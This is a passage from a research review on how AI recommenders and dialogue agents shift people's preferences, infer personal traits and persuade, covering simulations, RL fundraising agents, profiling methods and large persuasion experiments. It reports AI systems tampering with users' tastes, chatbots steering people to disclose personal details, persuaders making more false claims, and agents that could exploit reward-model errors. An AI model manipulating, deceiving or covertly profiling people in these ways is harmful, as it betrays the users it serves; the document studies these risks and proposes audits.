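Carroll and colleagues propose a way to detect such effects before a new recommender reaches anyone. They first train a model on past records of what users saw and what they chose. The model infers each user's current tastes and predicts how these will change. They then simulate the same users twice, once with the new policy and once with a baseline they consider safe, and compare the results:

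D = Σ E[value of the chosen items under tastes formed by the new policy − value of the same items under tastes formed by the baseline]

The sum runs over time. In the example above, with the user's original tastes as the baseline, D is 395 − 200 = 195 for the gossip feed and 0 for the gardening feed. A large D is a reason to investigate the policy, but not proof that the policy does harm.

To test the method, they simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle. The users all began in roughly the same region and gradually adopted tastes that their feed made more rewarding. Users chose more predictably in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from them by moving them there. The table gives average totals for 1,000 simulated runs, where zero corresponds to indifference.

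| What the recommender was trained on | Engagement | Same items judged by initial tastes | Same items judged by tastes formed on a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with a penalty for D | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training the recommender on long-term engagement raised engagement by 31%, by recommending items that users would originally have been indifferent to. The penalty prevented this but cut engagement by 30%, to below the short-sighted recommender's level. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but it might matter to a platform that depends on advertising.

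These figures use the simulated users' true tastes, which nobody can observe in real people. When the researchers used their learned model instead, their estimate of D for the long-term recommender, measured against initial tastes, was 4.30, compared with a true value of 7.57. The model's estimates still ranked the penalised recommender as safer, so they were useful as a warning, but they understated the long-term recommender's shift by over 40%.

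The simulation was also favourable to the method. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which reinforcement learning's incentive to change users would affect its recommendations, and the simulated users had to pick something from every feed. The method also needs a rule that links tastes to choices, which has to be guessed for real users.

### Choosing the baseline

The result also depends on which baseline counts as safe. If the baseline is people's initial tastes, every change is suspect, including a new love of jazz. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently, whom a system tied to an outdated model of their interests would serve poorly. Krueger and colleagues would rather remove the incentive to change people than reward a system for keeping them the same, since people also change their minds because of good arguments.

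Carroll and colleagues' other baseline is a feed of randomly chosen items, which they use to approximate how tastes would develop without a recommender. But a random feed also influences people. If most of a site's videos are gossip, most of a random feed will be gossip too. In their simulation, the random feed drew users towards one of the two predictable regions.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) tried the random baseline on an Indian platform by replacing some users' personalised posts with random posts in their language. Exposure to toxic posts fell most among people with a strong interest in them, while the feeds of people with average tastes changed little. Comparing feeds with a random one therefore tends to flag people with unusual tastes, including those who had these tastes before they joined.

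Earlier versions of the system may already have changed existing users' tastes, and a forecast that starts from their present tastes misses that change. Carroll and colleagues suggest estimating each person's tastes on arrival and simulating their whole history again under another policy, but their model was less accurate at this than at predicting forward from the present.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one limit on how far a system may move someone's preferences in a single step and another on the total change over a longer period. These limits leave room for ordinary change, but they still require a baseline, and according to the paper the right baseline depends on the person's culture and stage of development.

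### Attitude change on real feeds

An experiment on X shows how hard it is to find a baseline that the algorithm hasn't already affected. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved users' attitudes on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to view Ukraine's president negatively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction.

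The accounts people followed may explain this. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in the chronological feed. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in users' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). The algorithm can therefore still affect what users see in a chronological feed, which limits how much a legal right to a feed without profiling can undo. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the study did not measure.

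This asymmetry may explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. It also supports one conclusion from the simulations, that early recommendations can have lasting effects on what a person sees and thinks. Otherwise, the result looks different from user tampering. X's algorithm promoted conservative content to both Democrats and Republicans, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans's policy pushed each user towards their own side. The experiment also found no effect on affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one.

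In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. Users who had these posts moved up felt about 2 points cooler towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who had them moved down felt about 2 points warmer. One of the researchers told Northeastern University that participants could not notice the reranking.

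A larger, longer experiment produced a similar effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap in feelings between the parties by about 1.5 points. One that added news from ideologically diverse sources significantly reduced polarisation. This is some evidence against the assumption that unfamiliar viewpoints drive people apart, although diverse news is not the same as partisan articles from the other side.

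The alternative rankings reduced active time on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes a day. More polarised users are therefore not always more profitable, and training a system on engagement would not consistently reward it for polarising them.

Very short exposure to slanted recommendations seems to have little effect on polarization. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found limited effects in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site resembling YouTube. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so these results cannot rule out the slow drift in the simulations.

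The feedback loop has also appeared on a real platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, the recommender learned from this behaviour, and the feed then shifted between categories of content. Engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. The recommender reinforced a change that the campaign had started, whereas in the simulations the recommender starts the change.

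These experiments show that feeds can change attitudes, usually by small amounts, but none shows that a recommender learned to change people because doing so increased its reward. To test that, a platform could randomly assign users to a recommender trained on immediate engagement, one trained on long-term engagement, or a holdout group that gets neither. After some months, it would offer everyone the same fixed selection of items. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing choices in this way when preferences can't be observed directly. If the groups chose differently, the recommenders had changed what people wanted, and the training records could show whether that change had increased the long-term reward.

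## Dialogue agents that infer a person's traits

A recommender learns about its users from their clicks. A dialogue agent can also ask them questions and change its approach during a conversation. The advertising companies discussed above either train their writing models on people's responses or give the models a personal profile, but none describes doing both. Zeng and colleagues, who work at the research arm of the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, did both in an agent that asks for charitable donations. It comes closest to the full mechanism, although they trained and tested it on simulated donors.

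### Asking for a donation, turn by turn

The agent draws on PersuasionForGood, a collection of 1,017 online conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to the charity Save the Children. Participants received $2 each and could donate part of it. They also reported their demographics and answered questionnaires on personality, moral views and values.

Zeng and colleagues treat a conversation of up to ten turns as a sequence of decisions. Each time the agent has to speak, its situation, or state, consists of two lists of numbers:

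s = [h, p]

The first list, h, has 384 numbers that summarise the dialogue so far. The second, p, has 81 numbers that describe the other party's personality, using the 32 attributes in PersuasionForGood. Twenty-five of these are measurements that take one number each, and seven are categories that take eight numbers each. The agent starts without a profile. At every turn, a small neural network trained on the participants' recorded attributes estimates p from the latest exchange.

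The agent then picks one of 27 persuasive strategies, such as a logical appeal, an appeal to the charity's credibility or praise for the donor. It uses a form of Q-learning, the algorithm from Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, that splits the estimated long-term reward of a strategy a into two parts:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + [A(s, a) − average of A over all 27 strategies]

V(s) measures how promising the situation is in general, and the bracketed term measures how much better or worse than average this strategy is. A personality estimate can improve both parts, but only the bracketed term affects which strategy the agent chooses. Suppose the estimate indicates that one person will probably give $1.50 and another 20 cents, but a logical appeal works best on both. The agent then predicts donations more accurately but still treats the two people the same way.

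A separate component searches the sentences that human persuaders used in PersuasionForGood and picks one that suits both the strategy and the conversation. A language model writes a reply only if nothing in the collection is close enough. Reinforcement learning therefore selects the type of appeal, and most of the wording comes from people.

The reward combines three signals:

r = w₁ × agreement + w₂ × donation − w₃ × change of mind

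The reward gives equal weight to agreement and donation, and it includes a penalty with half that weight for people who agree to donate and then give nothing, or the reverse. Zeng and colleagues added this penalty to discourage empty promises. But a person who reconsiders for a good reason lowers the reward as much as one who agreed without meaning to give, so training also favours strategies that stop people from having second thoughts.

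### What the personality estimate added

Mistral-7B, a small open language model, played the donor. The researchers generated 1,000 simulated conversations for training and 240 to test each version of the agent. Versions with the personality estimate generally earned more total reward than versions without it. The version that used both the estimate and the change-of-mind penalty received the highest donations. The penalty was also associated with fewer changes of mind. Zeng and colleagues present these results as curves and do not quantify the improvement.

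Three small models predicted the rewards from the dialogue. On PersuasionForGood data, they explained 1.5% of the variation in agreement, 15.5% in donations and 6.3% in changes of mind. The figure for agreement is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although agreement carries as much weight in the reward as donation. The researchers also used predicted rewards to judge the finished agents, so an agent that had learned to exploit the predictors' errors could score as well as one that had learned to persuade. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may have affected the policy.

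It is also unclear what the personality estimates measured. The researchers did not give Mistral-7B a fixed character to play, so the simulated donor had no true personality to check the 81 numbers against. They could check the estimates only against the real participants' recorded attributes. They looked for combinations of estimated traits that correlated with combinations of real ones, and the five best matches were statistically significant. This is evidence that a short exchange reveals something about a person, but the estimates left much of the variation unexplained, and a match between combinations does not show that the estimate of any single trait is accurate.

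The estimate also comes from an exchange already included in the agent's summary of the dialogue. The estimate can still help by adding knowledge from the questionnaires about how people with certain traits talk. In these tests, though, the agent applied that knowledge to a language model, whose way of talking may have no connection with any such trait.

In the sample conversation that Zeng and colleagues print, the simulated donor has barely heard of the charity but offers to contribute in its third reply. When the agent asks how much it would like to give, the donor replies with a question the fundraiser should be asking, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?" The highest donation in the reward scheme is also $2. An agent that earns more from such a donor has not necessarily learned anything about people. The study is better evidence that a small research team with one ordinary graphics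 card can build the full loop, from profile to strategy to reward.

### Obtaining a profile from conversation

Nothing in that reward pays the agent for getting to know the donor. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, do pay for it, in a method they call RLPA. A simulated user, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, receives a profile with entries for preferences, personality traits and goals. At each turn, the model in training writes a reply and its current guess at the user's profile. Its profile reward is

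2 × correct entries / (entries guessed + entries in the real profile)

If the real profile has ten entries and the model guesses four, three of them correctly, its reward is 2 × 3 / (4 + 10) = 0.43. If it later guesses nine and gets eight right, the reward rises to 0.84. Wrong guesses and missing entries both lower this reward. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini assigns a second reward based on how well the reply suits the profile the model has inferred.

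This training raised a small open model's score on a test of personalised conversation from 8.0 to 73.4, while training the same model on fixed pairs of better and worse replies raised it to 45.3. When the test users had types of attribute that did not occur in training, the model scored 52.7 with this training and 27.3 with fixed pairs. GPT-4o, a much larger model, had similar scores of 74.6 and 54.7 on the two tests when prompted to criticise its own answers. The small model had therefore learned a fairly general ability to infer users' traits, at least with simulated users.

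Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, pay for learning about the user in a different way. Their agent keeps a belief, b, which assigns a probability to each type of user it might be talking to. After each exchange it earns a bonus for any improvement in that belief:

bonus = γφ(b after the exchange) − φ(b before the exchange)

In one version, φ is the probability that the agent gives to the user's true type, minus the probability it would give by guessing. Suppose a tutor doesn't know whether a pupil prefers hands-on activities or stories and gives each a 50% chance. It asks the pupil, and after the answer it raises the probability of the right type to 90%. Then φ rises from 0 to 0.4, and the bonus is about 0.4 if γ is close to 1. In tests with simulated pupils and simulated users of a fitness adviser, the agent trained with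 the bonus learned more about them and adapted to them better than one trained without it.

Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that a bonus of this form does not change which policy is best. The bonus only helps training find that policy sooner, so the main reward still determines what the agent uses its knowledge for. An agent rewarded for giving a good lesson learns about pupils in order to teach them, but if the reward is for donations, the same bonus speeds up the search for whatever makes each person give.

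RLPA's profile reward lacks this property. It scores the accuracy of the whole profile at every turn, so a fact learned early raises the reward on every later turn. That gives the model an incentive to collect facts that it will never need for a reply.

Both methods are meant to make assistants more helpful, and some personal facts clearly serve that purpose. A fitness adviser, for example, should know about an injury before it recommends an exercise. But the reward for an accurate profile doesn't depend on how the profile will be used, so someone building a persuasive agent could use either method without changing that part of the training. Both methods also require the user's real attributes during training. These are easy to get for simulated users, but for real users, who are harder, a company would need questionnaires or existing customer records.

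### People who would rather not tell

RLPA's simulated users had instructions to reveal their profiles gradually. Real people have no such instructions and may have reasons to keep quiet.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, studied this kind of inference with conversation games in which players try to work out what others are hiding. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports that 16,000 people took part and had an incentive not to share information if their conversation partner was an AI. Gausen, who works at AISI, called the AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secret information but did not say how large their advantage was. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) also lists such inference among the findings of two years of studies with more than 80,000 participants. The stakes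 in these games are made up, and players may guard their secrets less carefully than they would real ones. The games are still stronger evidence than RLPA's results, because the players had something to gain by holding back.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* reports a randomised trial with 502 people, some of whom talked to chatbots instructed to draw out personal details. These people disclosed significantly more than those who talked to an ordinary chatbot. According to the researchers' summary, HASP Lab's *Malicious LLMs deceive people*, the approaches that imitated friendly conversation worked especially well, and many participants did not notice that the chatbot was steering them towards personal topics. The researchers used only instructions, but reinforcement learning that rewards accurate profiles might find such approaches without anyone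 asking for them, because sympathy that leads people to talk about themselves would raise the reward.

A persuader may not need a conversation to learn about a person. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026) describes an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources that anyone can search online. It answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts as well as professional investigators did, at one eighteenth of the cost. In one case it worked out a home address from an email domain that contained the street's initials and the house number. The volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate, and their median estimate of how long a person would take to compile one was 30 hours. The agent only gathers facts, but any of the systems above could use its dossiers as starting profiles.

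### Which facts help to persuade

Even an accurate profile can be of little use to a persuader. Park and colleagues examined which facts about people helped models predict changes of mind on Reddit, and found that demographics contributed little. With one large open model, their method raised the F1 score from 33% to 47%, while a demographic profile gave a score of about 38%. With GPT-4o mini, a demographic profile lowered the score from 25% to 8%.

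Before searching a user's old posts, Park and colleagues' method identifies what would be useful to know about that person in the particular argument. For a post on health policy, it might search for signs of whether the user puts individual choice above collective benefit. Users had 784 old posts on average and 19,000 at most, but the profile draws on only about five. Park and colleagues trained the method by rewarding searches and summaries that led to correct predictions, so people didn't have to judge which facts matter.

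When the researchers compared the most and least useful of a person's old posts for the same new post, the least useful were more likely to share its topic. No type of fact helped in every case. Information about how a person reasons improved predictions for political value judgements but made them worse for value judgements on social and moral questions. Unlike a customer record, a profile for persuasion is therefore selected anew for each argument, and the useful part may be a harmless old comment about something else.

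A less alarming interpretation of these results is that much of what the method found was information that suited a particular model, or noise in the scores, and only part of it was information about the person. Park and colleagues ranked the same records by how much they helped each of three prediction models, and the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.08. A record that revealed a real weakness in a person's resistance to argument should have helped more than one model.

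### Signs of an inferred profile

Each design leaves different evidence. A model trained with RLPA writes out its guess at the user's profile at every turn, so anyone with access to the operator's logs could read it. Park and colleagues' profiles are also plain text. The KDDI agent stores 81 numbers, 25 of which correspond directly to measured attributes, and an investigator who knew the order of the list could interpret those. An agent that adapts to the conversation without keeping a separate profile would leave only the conversation.

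An outsider can adapt the paired-profile test to these systems. The systems start without profiles, so the two test users have to reveal the difference between them while they talk. They might follow the same script except for one early remark, such as a mention of living alone. If the agent later makes different appeals to the two users over many repetitions, it is responding to that remark. Running the same script on the original model would help to show whether the agent learned this in training.

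The agent's questions are another sign that it is inferring traits. A charity's agent has to ask how much someone wants to give, but it has less need to ask how they get on with their children. An auditor could count the questions that the stated task does not require and check whether the number rose during training. This would catch behaviour that people in the 502-person trial often missed, but not an agent that infers traits from what people say unprompted.

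Operators can run a better test, because the KDDI agent's design includes a switch that removes the personality estimate from the state. By removing the estimate for a random group of users, an operator could measure what it adds and which people it affects. Zeng and colleagues used the switch only to compare versions of the agent in simulation.

### Whether the tactics would work on people

Developers can use simulated targets repeatedly at little cost and examine them in ways that they cannot examine people. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that probes the simulated target's beliefs during the conversation and rewards the persuader for progress along the way, whereas an ordinary reward comes only at the end. Persuaders trained this way did substantially better than those rewarded only for the outcome. Without being instructed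 to, they learned to find out why the target was unconvinced before trying to change its mind. They also succeeded against language models that were not used in their training.

That last result is about other language models, which may share weaknesses that people lack. One such weakness is that they are easily persuaded. Acikgoz and colleagues found in August 2026 that a single false argument can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested models over several turns of misleading persuasion and checked their position after each turn. Under these conditions, GPT-4o answered only 27% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of academic knowledge. GPT-4o is an old model, but the simulated people in the studies above were models of its generation or weaker.

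If false claims work this well on the target, training will reward the persuader for making them. The evidence on people is less clear. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined what persuaders said in conversations and which features were associated with success. Language models made false statements in 51% of their conversations, but in one analysis only flattery and misleading statements were independently associated with success. A simulated donor with no memory of earlier conversations also can't learn from them that the agent lies. A policy trained on such donors could therefore develop a habit of lying that might make real people trust it less over time, after it had already misled some of them.

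A simulated target that is harder to persuade would not necessarily solve the problem, because models and people also respond to different things. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements about whether an argument would change their minds with whether it had changed people's minds. All the models agreed only slightly with the human outcomes. They gave too much weight to signs of credibility and to staying close to the topic, and too little to novelty and emotional engagement. Asking the models to judge as outside observers made all of them harder to persuade, but by different amounts for different persuasion strategies, so the mismatch remained. Even the strongest model tested showed this mismatch.

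If simulated donors respond differently from real ones, training can favor the wrong strategy. Suppose an appeal to the charity's reputation persuades 60% of simulated donors and a moving story persuades 40%, but the figures for real people are 10% and 15%. The agent learns to talk about reputation and raises less money from real people than it would have with the story. The personality estimate could make this worse, because the agent would also learn which kinds of simulated donor respond to which appeal, and those patterns may not exist in real people.

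Some of what an agent learns in simulation probably carries over to real people. Finding out someone's objection before answering it makes sense with any audience, and the KDDI agent mostly uses sentences that people once said to real potential donors. Language models also learned to talk from human writing, and their responses agree at least slightly with people's. There is better evidence that agents can infer a profile than that they can use one, since AISI's games and the 502-person trial both involved real people who revealed information.

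Gausen argues for experiments on people because simulated conversations can show whether a system produces persuasive arguments, but the effect of those arguments depends on who hears them, what they already believe and how long they are exposed. For the KDDI agent, the decisive experiment would randomly assign real donors to talk to the agent with its personality estimate switched on or off, then compare their donations. Zeng and colleagues leave conversations with real users to future work. The personality estimate may make only a modest difference, because personalisation was not among the strongest influences on persuasion in AISI's experiments with more than 76,000 people.

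## Experiments on how much personalisation adds

AISI's experiments used real people instead of simulated targets and measured the effect of personal data separately from other influences. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three of them. In these, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 positions on subjects from healthcare to national security.

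Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes and seven turns on average. The effect of a conversation is the difference between their average final rating and a control group's, which had no such conversation. Across all the versions the researchers tested, the average effect was 9.4 percentage points. With GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

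### Choosing the most persuasive reply

To test whether training could make a model more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a person's opinion would change. They used this copy as the reward model. At each turn in the later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in the last experiment), and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

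This is best-of-k selection with a reward learned from real changes of opinion, so the persuader's weights never change.

With two open models from Meta's Llama family, selection added 2.32 pp to an effect of 7.3 pp. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, saw its effect rise from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Selection helped less with commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. It added 0.80 pp in one experiment and nothing measurable in another, for a weighted average of 0.63 pp on top of an effect of 9.8 pp.

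A simple statistical model helps to explain the difference. If the persuasive effects of the candidate replies follow a bell curve, picking the reply with the best prediction should gain

gain = ρ × σ × cₖ

where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' effects, ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual effects, and cₖ is the average size of the largest of k random draws from a standard bell curve. For 12 candidates cₖ is 1.63, and for 20 it is 1.87, so the eight extra candidates raise the gain by only 15%. Halving the variety of the candidates halves it. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that commercial models gained less because their replies to the same conversation are more alike.

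The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This training did change the models' weights, but it increased persuasion by only 0.26 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Comparing the weights before and after would therefore have detected only this training, which had little effect.

### Three ways to use personal data

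In the first experiment, the researchers added the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it to the persuader's instructions. In the second, they fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which came with a fuller profile. The profile contained the rating and explanation plus nine attributes: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion, and how much the issue mattered to the participant.

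The most advanced method used an individual reward, giving this profile to the reward model. About half of the reward model's training conversations included the participant's profile, so it could learn which replies work on which people. When new participants talked to the persuader, the system randomly decided whether to give the reward model their profile. This random withholding measures how much the profile adds to the selection of replies.

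Averaged over all methods and experiments, personal data added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. The average weights each estimate by its precision, so the largest comparisons count most. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a twentieth of the conversation's effect without personal data. No method, including the personalised reward model, added more than 1 percentage point in any experiment.

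Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for theories in which people respond to political messages in much the same way, which would leave little to gain from matching messages to the person. But the reward model may also have failed to learn differences that exist, and the pooled figure can't be used to tell which explanation is right. About half of the 56,283 conversations came with profiles, or roughly 40 per issue, which is very little data for learning that one argument about rail fares works on young graduates and another on retired conservatives.

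The comparison also understates the value of knowing the person, because over seven turns people tend to say what they think and why, and the persuader can respond to that even without being given personal data. The 0.43 pp therefore measures only the effect of adding questionnaire data to what the conversation reveals.

These experiments lacked several parts of the full mechanism. The profiles came from a short survey and contained no purchases, clicks or old messages. The persuader had no long relationship with participants, so it could not try an appeal one week and return with a better one the next. Nobody trained the policy on the individual reward, either. That may matter a lot, because selecting from 12 candidates can make a reply at most 12 times as likely. A reply that the model would write once in a million attempts would still be rare, whereas training the policy could make it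 common.

In an earlier and simpler test, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 people's attributes and had it write single political messages. The targeted messages were persuasive, but no more so than generic ones, even when GPT-4 received more attributes. One explanation they offer is that GPT-4 misjudged what people in narrow demographic groups believe. When two critics warned against treating the result as final, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) and repeated that the result might be a lower bound for what such models can do. The small gain in the later experiments is consistent with that.

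### Why facts did more

Personal data had the smallest effect of the main changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. The figure for more computing power is a prediction from the trend across models.

| Change | Effect without it (pp) | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 8.6 | 3.50 |
| Reward model on open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
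| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Reward model on commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Personal data, all methods | 8.5 | 0.43 |

The instruction to use facts was one of eight that the researchers assigned at random. Another told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and the rest described techniques from research on persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The instruction to use facts worked best. Two of the more psychological techniques, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing, did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive.

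Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the versions, and for 75% among commercial models. Participants' reports of how much they had learned followed the same pattern.

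Facts may have this advantage because they move most people in the same direction. Someone who learns that a policy has cut hospital waiting times has a reason to view it more favourably, whether they are 25 or 70. A model that can produce twenty such points in nine minutes becomes more persuasive to almost everyone, whatever it knows about them.

The link is less firm than the percentages suggest, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random but not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts also changes a reply's length, tone and structure. Information density also cannot explain most of the reward model's effect. Selection raised the number of claims from the open models by 1.15 per conversation, which at 0.30 pp per claim accounts for about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain. The reward model must also have selected for other features of the replies, which the published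 analysis does not identify.

### The cost in accuracy

Changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web access rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted those scoring above 50 as accurate. By that standard, 81% were accurate. Selection by the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points on the open models. Training by imitation, which did not make them more persuasive, raised it by 4.89 percentage points.

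Other changes reduced accuracy far more. When the researchers instructed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The March 2025 version was much more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The accuracy ratings correlated well with those of two professional fact-checkers (0.84), although this check covered only 198 messages, all from one version of GPT-4o.

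The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers instructed the larger Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, but it was no more persuasive. Among versions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of reliable ones and uses weaker material. However, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found a link between misleading statements and success, so the question is not settled.

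Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to identify the conversations with the most effective combinations of model, instructions, selection and personal data. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 percentage points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. As a by-product, they contained nearly seven inaccurate claims each (30% of 22.5 checkable claims), compared with about one in the average conversation (16% of 5.6).

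An outsider can look for these changes by saving a chatbot's answers to the same questions before and after an update, counting the checkable claims and testing how many are true. If the later answers contained more claims and a smaller share were true, that would be a reason to ask the operator what it had rewarded in training. It would not prove that the operator had trained for persuasion, because the two versions of GPT-4o differed in the same way and OpenAI has not published the cause.

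### Debates with GPT-4

A much-cited experiment seemed to find a large benefit from personal data. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate online for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

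When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than with a human who didn't have them (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time (odds of 1.812 to 1, or 1.812 / 2.812).

This comparison changes two things, because it replaces a human with GPT-4 and adds the personal data. GPT-4 without the six facts had odds 21.9% higher than a human, a difference that could be chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so GPT-4's odds were about 49% higher with the facts than without them. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changed the p-value to 0.07 because of a calculation error, with a confidence interval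 from −2.9% to +127.6%. It concludes that comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts cannot, on its own, establish any extra advantage from personalisation.

With 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 groups, the interval is wide enough to include no effect, an effect as small as the one in AISI's experiments, and a doubling of the odds. The best estimate is still large, and the debate format may have made personal data more useful. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, which left no room to present many facts, so the choice of argument mattered more. Participants also defended a side whether or not they believed in it, so what they wrote was a poor guide to their real views, and a profile would give GPT-4 information that the conversation did not.

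Salvi and colleagues found no difference in writing style between GPT-4 with the six facts and GPT-4 without them. They suspect that the facts changed which issues it raised. An auditor who compared only tone or vocabulary would miss such a change. Human debaters got no measurable benefit from the same facts, though they had only a few minutes to use them.

### Stocks and flood barriers

Two experiments from 2026, both with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, tested personalisation on decisions instead of political opinions and got opposite results. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) recruited 240 Americans who had invested in shares before. Participants ranked three unnamed pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed them with the AI, and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had fixed in advance. It used the same company data and sequence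 of arguments for everyone.

For half of the participants, the AI connected each argument to their circumstances, such as age, occupation, income, household or values. It also adapted its way of talking to the personality of half of the participants, chosen separately, which made four groups of 60 people.

With arguments about people's circumstances, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. These arguments roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

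The AI's rankings rotated through all six possible orders, so they did not depend on the participant. Investors do have reason to consider their age and income, but the AI used a participant's age or income only to argue for whichever order it had to defend.

Participants rated the personalised AI no more trustworthy, likeable or correct than the other version. But they said it had influenced them more, with an average rating of 5.2 instead of 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. A company that monitored only satisfaction and trust would have missed this difference.

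In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested 407 people in the UK with an invented story about a city planning a flood barrier. Participants read the experts' advice to set money aside for the project's risks and decided whether to approve it. They then questioned an AI assistant, which used the same prepared points with everyone to argue against the experts. For half of the participants, it explained these points in terms of their job, studies or hobbies. Independently of that, it either used a neutral tone or added warm greetings, praise and emojis.

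The experiment measured persuasion by how far confidence in the experts fell on a scale from 0 to 100. Personal explanations alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive than the plain version, and so did warmth alone. With both together, it was about as persuasive as the plain version. Decisions did not differ measurably between groups. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the money rejected it after talking to the assistant.

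The two 7-point losses are uncertain. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 9.5 points, so it would often have missed smaller ones. Estimates that only just reach significance in such a study tend to be too large. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, neither loss remained significant, although the personal explanations had themselves changed length and readability.

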